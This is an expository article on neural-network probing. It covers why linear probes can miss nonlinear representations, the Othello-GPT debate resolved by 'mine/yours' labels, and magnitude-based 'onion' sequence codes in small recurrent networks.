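# Nonlinear representations that weak probes miss, and how to admit stronger decoders

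## Why probes are kept weak, and what that can hide

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries while it processes an input. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations. A hidden state is the list at one layer and, for a network that reads text, at one position in the text. To probe a network, a researcher collects many hidden states, labels each with some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, and trains a second model to predict the label from the hidden state alone. The network itself does not change during this training. The second model is called the probe, and the property together with its labelling is called the target. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers had trained classifiers on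 recordings of brain activity for more than a decade before several groups applied the technique to artificial networks around 2016.

A probe that predicts well on inputs outside its training data shows that the hidden state carries something about the target. How much more it shows depends on what the probe can compute for itself. A linear probe, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, has the form

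ŷ = g(W h + b),

where h is the hidden state, W and b are learned numbers, and g turns the resulting scores into a prediction. Each class gets one weighted sum of the entries of h, and the largest sum wins. With two classes this comes down to a single weighted sum and a threshold, so all the probe can do is cut the space of hidden states in two along a flat boundary. An MLP probe (short for multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of layered network) puts at least one hidden layer in between:

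ŷ = g(W₂ σ(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂).

Here σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, often max(0, z). Without it, the two matrices could be multiplied into one and the probe would be linear. σ makes this an expressive probe, meaning one that can compute functions no linear probe can.

The usual advice is to keep the probe weak. Barez and colleagues tell researchers to use the least expressive probe they can unless they have a reason to use a stronger one. A linear probe can compute so little that a correct answer is mostly evidence about the network. Many researchers also expect a linear probe to be enough because of what they believe about how networks store information.

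### The linear representation hypothesis

Early work on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language models, found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed direction represented gender. In image classifiers, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio found in 2016 that object categories become easier to separate linearly from one layer to the next. Such findings led to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions, and that the strength of a concept in a hidden state is roughly the length of that state's projection onto the concept's direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

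The phrase covers two claims, which Lewis Smith (2024) separated in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the weak form well supported but the strong form much more speculative, since finding many linear features is poor evidence that no other kind exists. A researcher who searches only with linear tools will find only linear features. Lee and colleagues go further and list counterexamples to the strong form. They also object that almost nothing could refute the weak form, because its defender can answer any counterexample by saying that this feature was not one of the "some".

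If the strong form holds, a linear probe with enough data would find any variable the network stores, so using weak probes would hide nothing. Under the weak form, a linear probe might fail either because the variable is absent or because the network stores it in a format the probe cannot read.

Another defence of linear probes does not need the hypothesis. Ivanova and colleagues report that many neuroscientists use only linear decoders because a linear readout imitates what the next brain region could extract. They accept this as a reasonable proxy in many studies but doubt that it carries over to language networks, where most steps from layer to layer are nonlinear. In the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, a standard component called the MLP block computes W₂ σ(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂, which is the MLP probe's formula without the final g. The next MLP block could therefore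 in principle read anything that a small MLP probe can read from a hidden state. Since information can be usable by the network without being linearly readable, a restriction to linear probes needs some further argument.

### What an unlimited probe would prove

If the network itself can read nonlinear formats, the obvious remedy is a stronger probe, but a probe with no limits can compute the target itself. Suppose a layer turns each input x into a hidden state h = f(x), and no two inputs share a hidden state, so f has an inverse. For any target y = t(x) that the input determines, a decoder can then get every answer right by first inverting f and then applying t. This works even for targets that play no part in anything the network does. It also works on an untrained network with random weights, provided that network also gives each input a different hidden state.

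Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". The light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye pass on the information the brain later uses to recognise a face or a chair, so a powerful enough decoder could name the object from retinal activity, but nobody concludes from this that the retina recognises objects. Ivanova and colleagues tie the problem to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It states that when each stage depends only on the stage before it, processing can lose information about a target but never add any. If an unlimited decoder can read something from a late layer, it can therefore also read it from every earlier layer and from the raw input. Researchers often want to know at which layer the network computed something, but the scores of an unlimited decoder can't show this.

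One might hope that real networks discard enough for the argument to lose its grip. Their components certainly look lossy. Normalisation throws away scale, and attention mixes many positions into one. For language models the hope is mostly vain, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved. Their theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the kind that predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. It assumes the following:

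- a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length;
- at least one attention head in each block;
- components that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU and tanh satisfy;
- random starting weights from any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian;
- training by a finite number of gradient-descent steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1, on single examples, batches or the whole dataset.

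Under these conditions, with probability one, any two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token.

The proof starts from the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states, which is a real-analytic function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution almost surely misses. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, random initial weights almost surely separate them all. Outside another set of measure zero, a gradient step cannot flatten a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero, so training does not make two prompts' hidden states coincide either.

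An adversary can still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also does not cover quantised weights (weights rounded to a few bits) or non-smooth activation functions. Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. They found none in quantised versions of several models either. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last, both well above the collision threshold of one millionth.

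Distinct hidden states can still be hard to decode. The same work recovers prompts exactly, 100 out of 100 from GPT-2 Small, but its algorithm runs the network itself on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state, and it needs the hidden states at every position. For recovery from the last state alone, the theorem guarantees only that a solution exists. An ordinary MLP probe, with a few hundred hidden units and a limited training set, is far weaker than the unlimited decoder in the argument, and how close it comes for a particular target has to be tested. But when a probe of such a model misses a property that the prompt determines, the theorem implies that the hidden state contained the information and the probe failed to extract it.

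### Two bits and their XOR

The difficulty can arise even in a hidden state with just two entries, a and b, each holding one bit. The four possible states are the corners of a square, and we assume they are equally common. The target is a XOR b, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree.

No linear probe gets all four corners right. It would need weights u and v and a constant c such that u·a + v·b + c is positive exactly when the bits differ. The two corners where they differ require u + c > 0 and v + c > 0, which add up to u + v + 2c > 0. The two corners where they agree require c ≤ 0 and u + v + c ≤ 0, which add up to u + v + 2c ≤ 0, a contradiction. A linear probe can get three corners right. The rule "a + b is greater than ½" is wrong only at (1, 1), for an accuracy of 75%. A probe fitted by logistic regression, the standard method, does worse. By symmetry, its best fit has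 all weights at zero and gives every corner a probability of one half.

Two hidden units are enough to fix this. Kang's lecture slides *L2 deep feedforward networks* give a solution in which the first unit computes max(0, a + b), the second computes max(0, a + b − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second.

| a | b | First unit | Second unit | Output | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
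| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So the MLP probe scores 100%. Did the network hold the XOR, or did the probe compute it?

Consider three networks that all have these four hidden states at the probed layer. A *copying* network passes a and b to its output unchanged, and none of its later layers combines them, so only the probe computes the XOR. A *comparing* network outputs whether the bits differ, and its next layer contains the same two units as the probe. This network uses the XOR, but it would be odd to say that the probed layer holds it, because the next layer computes it from a and b. A *masking* network uses some bit x in a later layer and stores it indirectly. It writes an unrelated random bit to the first axis as a, and writes whether x differs from a to the second axis as b. A later layer recovers x as a XOR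 b, so in this network the XOR is exactly the information that the probed layer stores for later use.

A probe's accuracy depends only on the hidden states and the labels. Both are identical across the three networks, so any given probe, whether linear or MLP, scores the same on all three. Refining the accuracy measure would not distinguish the networks, because they differ in how their later layers use the hidden states.

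Two errors follow from this. Someone who trusts the MLP probe will conclude that the copying network carries a variable that the probe itself computed from its parts. Someone who allows only linear probes will conclude that the masking network does not carry x, when it stores x in another format and depends on it. Weak probes guard against the first error but make the second more likely. Barez and colleagues list "concluding that a property is not encoded" from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing, but researchers who use linear probes by default will be tempted to do it often. The first error can at least be partly checked with the control task, which gives the probe random labels to see how much it can learn by itself.

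### What counts as genuinely nonlinear

A linear probe failed and an MLP probe succeeded on all three networks, so that result can't define nonlinear storage. Under a stricter definition, a representation of a variable is genuinely nonlinear if it meets three conditions: the network uses the variable, no fixed linear readout recovers it, and this remains true even after a sensible relabelling of the target.

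*The network uses the variable.* Later computation must depend on the variable, so that changing it in the hidden state changes the output as predicted. Without this condition, the copying network would qualify, and so would nearly any complicated function of the prompt in an injective language model. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, when a feature becomes readable at some layer, from its use by the rest of the computation. Probes can provide evidence of formation, but testing for use requires an intervention.

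*No fixed linear readout finds it.* "Fixed" means one set of weights for every input. In the masking network, x equals b when a is 0 and 1 − b when a is 1, so a readout that switched between two rules would be linear in each case, but the switching is itself a nonlinear step. The condition covers only how a feature is read, which is a separate question from how the network writes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) accordingly splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that features enter the hidden state as directions and that a linear decoder can recover them. If at most k of m possible features are active at once, classical results guarantee that on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough to store all m, provided the decoder may be nonlinear. A network could therefore write every feature linearly even though a linear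 probe fails to recover them.

*Relabelling the target does not help.* The masking network meets the first two conditions but fails this one. If the target "x" is replaced with "x differs from a", the second axis gives the answer directly, because x is represented linearly relative to a. A researcher who thought of the new label would need no stronger decoder. A relabelling is "sensible" only if the new label still describes the same thing and follows from the input by a rule that anyone could state without looking at the hidden states. Without these limits, people could redefine every counterexample away. Relabelling within them has already overturned one well-known finding of nonlinearity. Lee and colleagues recount that, in a transformer trained on the board game Othello, linear probes did poorly at telling black discs from white but were almost always right once the labels became "mine"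 and "yours".

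## Othello: a board that is linear only relative to the player to move

The best-known dispute over a nonlinear representation in a transformer concerns the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs flip to that colour. A move can change squares far from where the disc lands, and a square can change colour many times in a game, so working out the position from a list of moves takes a fair amount of computation.

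In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on such lists. Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, hidden states of 512 numbers, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre four. Its only task was to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. On games outside the training data, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When Li and colleagues removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on unseen sequences was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

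They then trained linear probes and MLP probes with a single hidden layer to label each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, at every layer of the network. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probes on a copy of the network with random weights. The error rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Layer | Linear probe, random network | Linear probe, trained network | MLP probe, random network | MLP probe, trained network |
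|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Training the network lowered the linear probe's error by only five to seven percentage points. The MLP probe did hardly better than the linear one on random weights, but its error fell as low as 1.7% on the trained network. A second network, trained on human championship games, gave errors between those of the random and trained networks, at about 24% for the linear probe and 9% to 13% for the MLP.

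None of this shows that later layers use the board, so Li and colleagues tried to edit it. They picked a position and a square, say one with a white disc, and changed the hidden state until the MLP probe reported a black disc there. The change was gradient descent on the hidden state h, with the probe's weights fixed:

h ← h − α ∂L/∂h,

where L is the probe's loss measured against the edited board and α is a step size. They edited the state at the most recent move from layer 4 onwards and repeated the edit at each later layer, because later layers also draw on unedited information and partly undo a single change. To score an edit, they took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted illegal moves included plus legal moves missed. Without an edit the average was 2.68 errors over 1,000 test cases, and with it 0.12. On 1,000 boards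 that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

So the network apparently used a representation of the board that linear probes could not decode. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda writes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had gone on record predicting that the MLP probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the network had learned a nonlinear representation.

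Olah turned out to be right. Nanda found the clue in 2023, in a project of about 20 hours, while looking at single neurons. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so relative to the player to move, the pattern is always the same, with an opposing disc on D1 and one of the player's own on E2. If C0, the next square on that diagonal, is empty, this pattern makes C0 a legal move.

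Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, applied the same idea to the whole board by keeping Li's trained network and replacing the labels black, white and empty with mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. This raised their linear probe's best accuracy from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of the best MLP probe on the old labels. At the earliest layer they list, the linear probe already scored 90.9% with the new labels.

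Editing the board also became simpler. Li's method ran several steps of gradient descent through the MLP probe. Nanda and colleagues instead added one vector to the hidden state at each layer, a multiple of the linear probe's direction for the desired label. To turn an opposing disc into one of the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square. They also tried a new kind of edit, removing a disc by adding the "empty" direction. They scored the edits as Li had.

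| Edit | No intervention | Gradient descent through the MLP probe | Adding the linear probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The predictions changed only when Nanda and colleagues edited enough layers, and in the earlier case studies Nanda sometimes had to adjust the size of the edit or move it to another layer. Still, editing along a single direction per square and label controlled the network at least as well as gradient descent through a nonlinear probe.

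### Why the colour probe failed

Take one occupied square. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"). Let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × t.

A disc labeled "mine" has the color of the player to move, black on black's turn and white on white's, and a disc labeled "yours" has the other color.

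Suppose the hidden state contains m and t as two linear coordinates, and a linear probe predicts the colour from the score u·m + v·t + c. A corner square shows the problem clearly because a disc there can't be trapped, so its colour never changes. Unless a player has to pass, m and t both change sign at every move. The table follows a black corner disc, then a white one, over two consecutive moves each.

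| Disc in the corner | To move | m | t | Colour (m × t) | Score of the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 | u + v + c |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | +1 | −u − v + c |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 | −u + v + c |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | −1 | u − v + c |

The two scores for a black disc average to c, and so do the two scores for a white disc, so no choice of u, v and c can put both black cases above a threshold and both white cases below it. This is the XOR problem of the previous section with +1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1. More training data or a search over more layers would not have helped, because the network's coordinate for the square changes sign each time the turn passes, while the label stays the same.

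The derivation also implies that a linear probe should succeed when the player to move is fixed, because colour then equals m (for t = +1) or −m (for t = −1). Nanda had trained one black/white/empty probe on odd moves and another on even moves, and each was nearly perfect. Their directions were close to negations of each other, and either probe worked fairly well on the other player's moves once its output was flipped. Li's linear probe was trained on all moves together, so one set of weights had to fit two opposite rules.

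How badly should such a probe do? It can still tell empty squares from occupied ones, since emptiness does not depend on whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues measured 98.9% accuracy on that distinction straight after the attention heads of the first layer. Suppose a probe gets emptiness exactly right and picks the colour of every disc by coin toss. After k moves there are 4 + k discs on the board, which over moves 1 to 59 averages to 34 of 64 squares, or 53%. The probe gets half of these wrong, for an error of about 26.6%. (For a constant guess of "empty", Li and colleagues give an error of 52.95% in their main text but 47% in a footnote. The disc count supports the first figure. The second would lower the estimate to 23.5%.)

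On random weights, Li's linear probe had an error of 26.7% to 28.9%, very near the coin-toss figure. On the trained network its error was somewhat lower, at 20.4% to 23.1%, while the same kind of probe in Nanda and colleagues' experiments was wrong about 25% of the time. Part of the improvement over a coin toss requires no information about individual discs. The player who has just moved has also just flipped some discs, so on average slightly more than half of the discs are "yours", and a probe that can read t will lower its error by guessing the colour of whoever moved last.

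A probe can also score well by using only who placed each disc. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that predicting the board from disc placement alone, ignoring every flip, gives 80% accuracy. In the same recheck, a linear probe for black, white and empty scored 74%. That is well above the chance level of 46%, but worse than the placement-only method, which leaves out the one difficult part of the game.

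### What each probe got right

The MLP probe's error fell from about 26% on random weights to 1.7% on trained ones, so it was detecting something that training had put into the hidden states. If a small MLP could work out the flips from what a random network retains of the moves, it would have scored well there too. Li and colleagues could not tell from the probe's success how the network encoded the board, though. Nanda guessed that the probe had found two linear features, "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour", and had combined them with an XOR. If so, the network did the hard part, tracking the flips, and the probe did one multiplication per square. A more limited nonlinear probe that can only multiply pairs of hidden-state entries could have computed the same product.

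The successful edits could not distinguish the two formats either. Within any one position t is fixed, so changing a disc's colour is the same as changing whether it belongs to the mover or the opponent. Interventions through a colour probe and through a mine/yours probe should therefore both work, and they did, with nearly equal error counts. Nanda and colleagues accordingly wrote that their results add to Li's and do not contradict them.

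The linear probe correctly indicated that the network has no fixed direction for "black disc on F5" that works on every move. The mistake was to conclude from this that the board had no linear form at all, when the problem was the choice of black and white as labels. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". People see black and white discs on an Othello board, but that distinction is of little use for predicting the moves of both sides.

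### Can relabelling rescue any failed probe?

The Othello board meets the first two conditions for a genuinely nonlinear representation. The edits show that the network uses it, and no fixed linear readout recovers black and white. It fails the third condition because a linear readout does work once the discs are relabelled "mine" and "yours". This relabelling is sensible because it describes the same discs and requires only knowing whose turn it is.

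If any labels were allowed, no linear probe's failure could count against the linear representation hypothesis, because someone could always find labels that work. For example, we could pick any direction in the hidden state and define the target as "whatever lies on the positive side", and a linear probe would read it perfectly. A defender of Li's original conclusion might therefore object that relabelling makes the hypothesis too easy to save.

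The Othello relabelling had none of this freedom, because it applies one rule, swapping the colours when white is to move, to every square in every game, with no adjustable numbers. The rules of Othello also gave a reason to expect it before looking at any hidden state. They treat the two sides alike, so if every disc changes colour, black's legal moves become white's. A network that works with "mine" and "yours" therefore needs one set of rules for legal moves instead of the two it would need with black and white. Nanda later noticed that Haoxing Du had made the same observation about networks that play Go.

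The player-relative label also fits several other facts about the network, which we would not expect if it had worked with the probe only by chance. These include the nearly opposite probes for odd and even moves and the edits by vector addition. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's, so the positions they attend to alternate between odd and even as the game goes on.

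The new labels need their own baseline because they might be easier to predict. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on a network with random weights, but this baseline is not much use because always guessing "empty" would score higher. Garg provides a better baseline, which predicts the board from where discs were placed and ignores flips. It is 81% accurate for mine, yours and empty, and 80% accurate for the colours. The linear probe reaches 99% on the new labels. The relabelling therefore barely changed the difficulty of the target, but it raised the linear probe's accuracy by 25 points.

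These considerations will not settle every case. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron equal to the square of their distance. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity in Newton's law. Nanda and colleagues suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. The objection also means that a claim to have found a genuinely nonlinear representation can meet the third condition only provisionally, since the right labels may be ones that nobody has tried. For some months, for example, the best evidence on Othello-GPT, including a working intervention, favoured a nonlinear board.

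### Smaller models, other architectures and single neurons

Other groups soon found the player-relative board for themselves. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and reports that edits along their directions made the network output almost only moves that were legal on the edited board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks with one to eight layers. In the eight-layer network, a linear probe for colours was between 74.9% and 75.8% accurate at every layer, while a probe for mine and yours rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the sixth and stayed there.

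Even a network with a single layer and a single attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of deeper ones. To test whether the networks used this board information, Hazineh and colleagues took two possible next moves, edited the hidden state after the second to match the board after the first, and checked whether the predictions changed accordingly. They did in a network with four layers and one head, much as in the full-sized one, but not in the one-layer networks.

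A player-relative linear board can therefore be present without the network using it, and the one-layer case would fail the *first* condition for a genuinely nonlinear representation, whatever labels one chose. This may be because a one-layer network has only a linear step after its single layer to turn the hidden state into move scores. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of discs along up to eight lines, which a single linear step cannot work out in general. Hazineh and colleagues saw something similar in the eight-layer network, where edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though the probe was close to its most accurate there. They suspect that the network has already extracted the relevant information from the board by then.

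Even in the middle layers, the network has ways to find legal moves other than using the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the correct moves often become readable at an earlier layer than the complete board does. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so simpler rules may be enough. Edits to the board still worked in that phase, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues proposed that several circuits run in parallel.

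Evidence from other architectures covers more models but reveals less about how they represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Instead of probing for the board, they learned a linear map from one model's final hidden states to another's and measured how similar the states were after mapping. The similarity was high, which suggests that the models learn much the same features of the game. It does not show whether those features are relative to the player, since two models that both stored absolute colours could match just as well.

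The most detailed support for the relabelling comes from individual neurons. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activation with a small decision tree, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about which squares are mine, yours or empty, which move came last, or which discs it flipped. In layer 5, such trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Trees given the linear probes' readings instead of the true board did about as well, as one would expect if these neurons read the board along roughly the directions that the probes found.

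Singh and colleagues then tested the rules by switching neurons off. For a given square, they chose the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern that makes the square legal, such as a particular diagonal, and set their activations to zero. Outside the central 4 × 4 area, this cut the network's probability for the square to less than 1% of its former value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different line did. The effect is specific to the pattern but only partial in most positions, so other mechanisms must contribute. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 also did not fit a short rule, which they attribute partly to rules too long for a tree of depth four and computations spread over many neurons. Their trees also describe little of how the network works out the flips.

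## How a recurrent network stores a sequence by magnitude

Much smaller networks, trained on the simpler task of repeating a list of random symbols, offer a better candidate for a genuinely nonlinear representation than Othello-GPT, whose board representation turned out to be linear once someone found the right labels. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found that the smallest of these networks give each symbol one direction and mark its place in the list by the size of the vector along that direction. They call this an onion representation because the network recovers the list by peeling off one layer at a time, starting with the largest.

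### The network and its task

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one token at a time, computing a new hidden state of fixed size from the previous state and the current token. Any information it will use later must fit in this one vector, whereas a transformer can attend to its hidden states at every earlier position.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a design from 2014, controls what survives in the state with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Call the old state hₜ₋₁ and the embedding of the current token xₜ. From these the GRU computes a candidate uₜ, a vector of proposed new values, and an update gate

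zₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b),

where W, U and b are learned and σ is now the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The new state mixes the old state with the candidate:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ.

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each entry of the state, or channel, has its own gate. When the gate is 1 (open), the candidate's value replaces the channel's old one. When it is 0 (closed), the current token leaves the channel unchanged. A further gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Csordás and colleagues preferred the GRU to the LSTM, a related and more widely used design, because a GRU has only one state vector and an LSTM has two.

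In the repeat task, the network reads one to nine tokens, each drawn at random from 30 symbols, followed by a special token that marks the start of the repeat phase. It must then output the same tokens in the same order, receiving its own previous output as input at each step (autoregressive feedback). The training set had a million sequences and the test set had 5,000 others. Over five training runs for each size, networks with 48 channels reproduced 95% of the test sequences exactly, and networks with 64 channels reproduced 97%. Networks with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 channels all reached 100% after rounding.

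### Peeling a sequence in the toy model

Csordás and colleagues built a toy model with no gates to show how magnitude alone can store a sequence. It has a state h, which starts at zero, and a scale s, which starts at 1. For each input token, the model adds s times the token's embedding to h, then multiplies s by 0.4. When the output phase begins, s is reset to −1 and is again multiplied by 0.4 after each step, so the same update now subtracts embeddings from h. At each output step, a linear classifier takes h and picks the token with the highest score. Only the embeddings and this classifier are learned, and all five training runs reached perfect accuracy on the validation data.

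Suppose the embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so that the amount of one token in h does not disturb the reading of another. The toy model stores the sequence (b, a, b) as

1·b + 0.4·a + 0.16·b = 1.16b + 0.4a.

It then gets the sequence back as follows.

| Output step | State | Largest component | Output | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16b + 0.4a | b | b | 1·b |
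| 2 | 0.4a + 0.16b | a | a | 0.4·a |
| 3 | 0.16b | b | b | 0.16·b |

The state is then zero. At step 1, the model subtracts only 1·b, the first position's share of the 1.16b. The remaining 0.16b represents the third token.

This works for sequences of any length only if the factor γ is at most one half. If the token at some position has weight w, the worst case is that all later positions hold one other token. Their weights then add up to w(γ + γ² + γ³ + …), which stays below wγ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.4 this limit is two thirds of w, so the current token always has the largest total weight. The limit reaches w at γ = ½. With γ = 0.6, the toy model would store (a, b, b, b) as a + 1.176b and wrongly output b first. For some factors above one half, even a perfect decoder would fail. At γ ≈ 0.618, for example, γ + γ² equals 1, so (a, b, b) and (b, a, a) are both stored as a + b.

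### How gates produce the scales

A GRU has no built-in scale, so it has to produce one with its update gates. Csordás and colleagues plotted these gates for each position in the sequence. In a network with 64 channels, all the gates start open, then gradually close in unison as the sequence goes on.

The update equation explains why this helps. A token's candidate enters the state multiplied by its own gate value, and every later step multiplies it by one minus that step's gate value. After L tokens, the token at position t therefore has the weight

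zₜ (1 − zₜ₊₁)(1 − zₜ₊₂) … (1 − z_L).

If the gates stayed at ½, three tokens would get the weights 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The newest token would dominate, and peeling would return the list backwards. But if the gates fall from 1 to 0.286 and then to 0.103, the weights come to about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, each 0.4 times the one before, as in the toy model. (This calculation treats the candidate as a fixed vector for each token. In a real GRU, it also depends on the earlier state.)

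In a network with 1,024 channels, the gates close sharply, and different channels close at different positions. While its gate is open, a channel holds the value from the latest token, and it keeps that value once the gate closes. Channels that close right after position 3 therefore preserve the third token, and a linear probe can read each position from its own set of channels. The same equation can produce either code, depending on how the gates close.

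These plots suggested the onion hypothesis, but the main evidence for it comes from edits, which changed a chosen token in the output of the 64-channel networks with 87% accuracy. The evidence for the subtraction during the output phase is less direct. The toy model works this way and the GRU plausibly does too, but Csordás and colleagues did not trace the subtraction through the GRU's weights.

Trained networks also follow the toy model only roughly. In the edits, each channel has its own learned scale for each position. If some channels fade faster than others, a token's vector changes direction as well as length from one position to the next. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, measured such a change in an LSTM trained to repeat English words given as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). The differences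 between the network's states before and after each phoneme were smaller at later positions. In three untrained networks of the same design, their size stayed flat, so training caused the shrinking. The differences for one phoneme also changed direction. They pointed in similar directions at nearby positions but were nearly perpendicular at distant ones.

Momeni and colleagues call this a spiral code, in which position sets both the size and the rotation of the vector. Surrounding phonemes might have caused the rotation, so they tested the code with edits that depended only on the position and the old and new phonemes. Edits with a rotation succeeded more often than those in the onion form. Their result comes from a single trained network, and real words have regularities that random symbols lack. Still, it's safer to treat exactly parallel vectors as a property of the toy model.

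### Why small networks use this code, and what it costs

Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to a lack of room in the network's state. A network that gives every combination of token and position its own direction needs 30 × 9 = 270 directions (they write 300). An onion code needs only 30, one per token, each used at nine magnitudes. States with 48 or 64 channels have room for 30 perpendicular directions but not for 270. A state with 512 channels has room for 270, and 512 is the smallest size at which they found a separate linear subspace for each position.

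The directions need not be exactly perpendicular, though, because a linear readout can tolerate some overlap. Garg and colleagues found that with k features active at once, the number of channels must grow roughly as k² for a linear readout but only as k for a nonlinear decoder, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here k is at most 9, so a nonlinear code could need far fewer channels. But the bounds leave out constant factors, so they don't determine whether 64 channels are too few.

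Another experiment by Csordás and colleagues suggests that 64 channels are enough to store the sequences linearly. They trained GRUs without feedback during the output phase. The onion code depends on that feedback, which identifies the token to subtract. The 64-channel networks still solved the task and stored most sequences in a linearly readable form. Only the 48-channel version had trouble. So a shortage of channels can't fully explain why 64-channel networks use the onion code when they get feedback. Feedback must also have made the onion code easier to learn than a linear one.

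The code's main drawback is that a reader can't read the fifth token without first removing the four before it. If it gets one of those wrong, it subtracts the wrong vector and corrupts what remains. This hardly matters for a network that always repeats the list from the beginning. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the code suits lists read in forward or reverse order and can't serve as a general memory.

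Numerical precision sets another limit. With a factor of 0.4, the ninth token has a weight of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. If a channel already holds a 1 for a token in first place, adding 0.0007 for the same token in ninth place does not change the stored value. Yet the GRUs learned the code easily in bf16. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many channels store the same information redundantly, making them more precise together than any one channel is alone. It is still unknown how many tokens such a code can hold.

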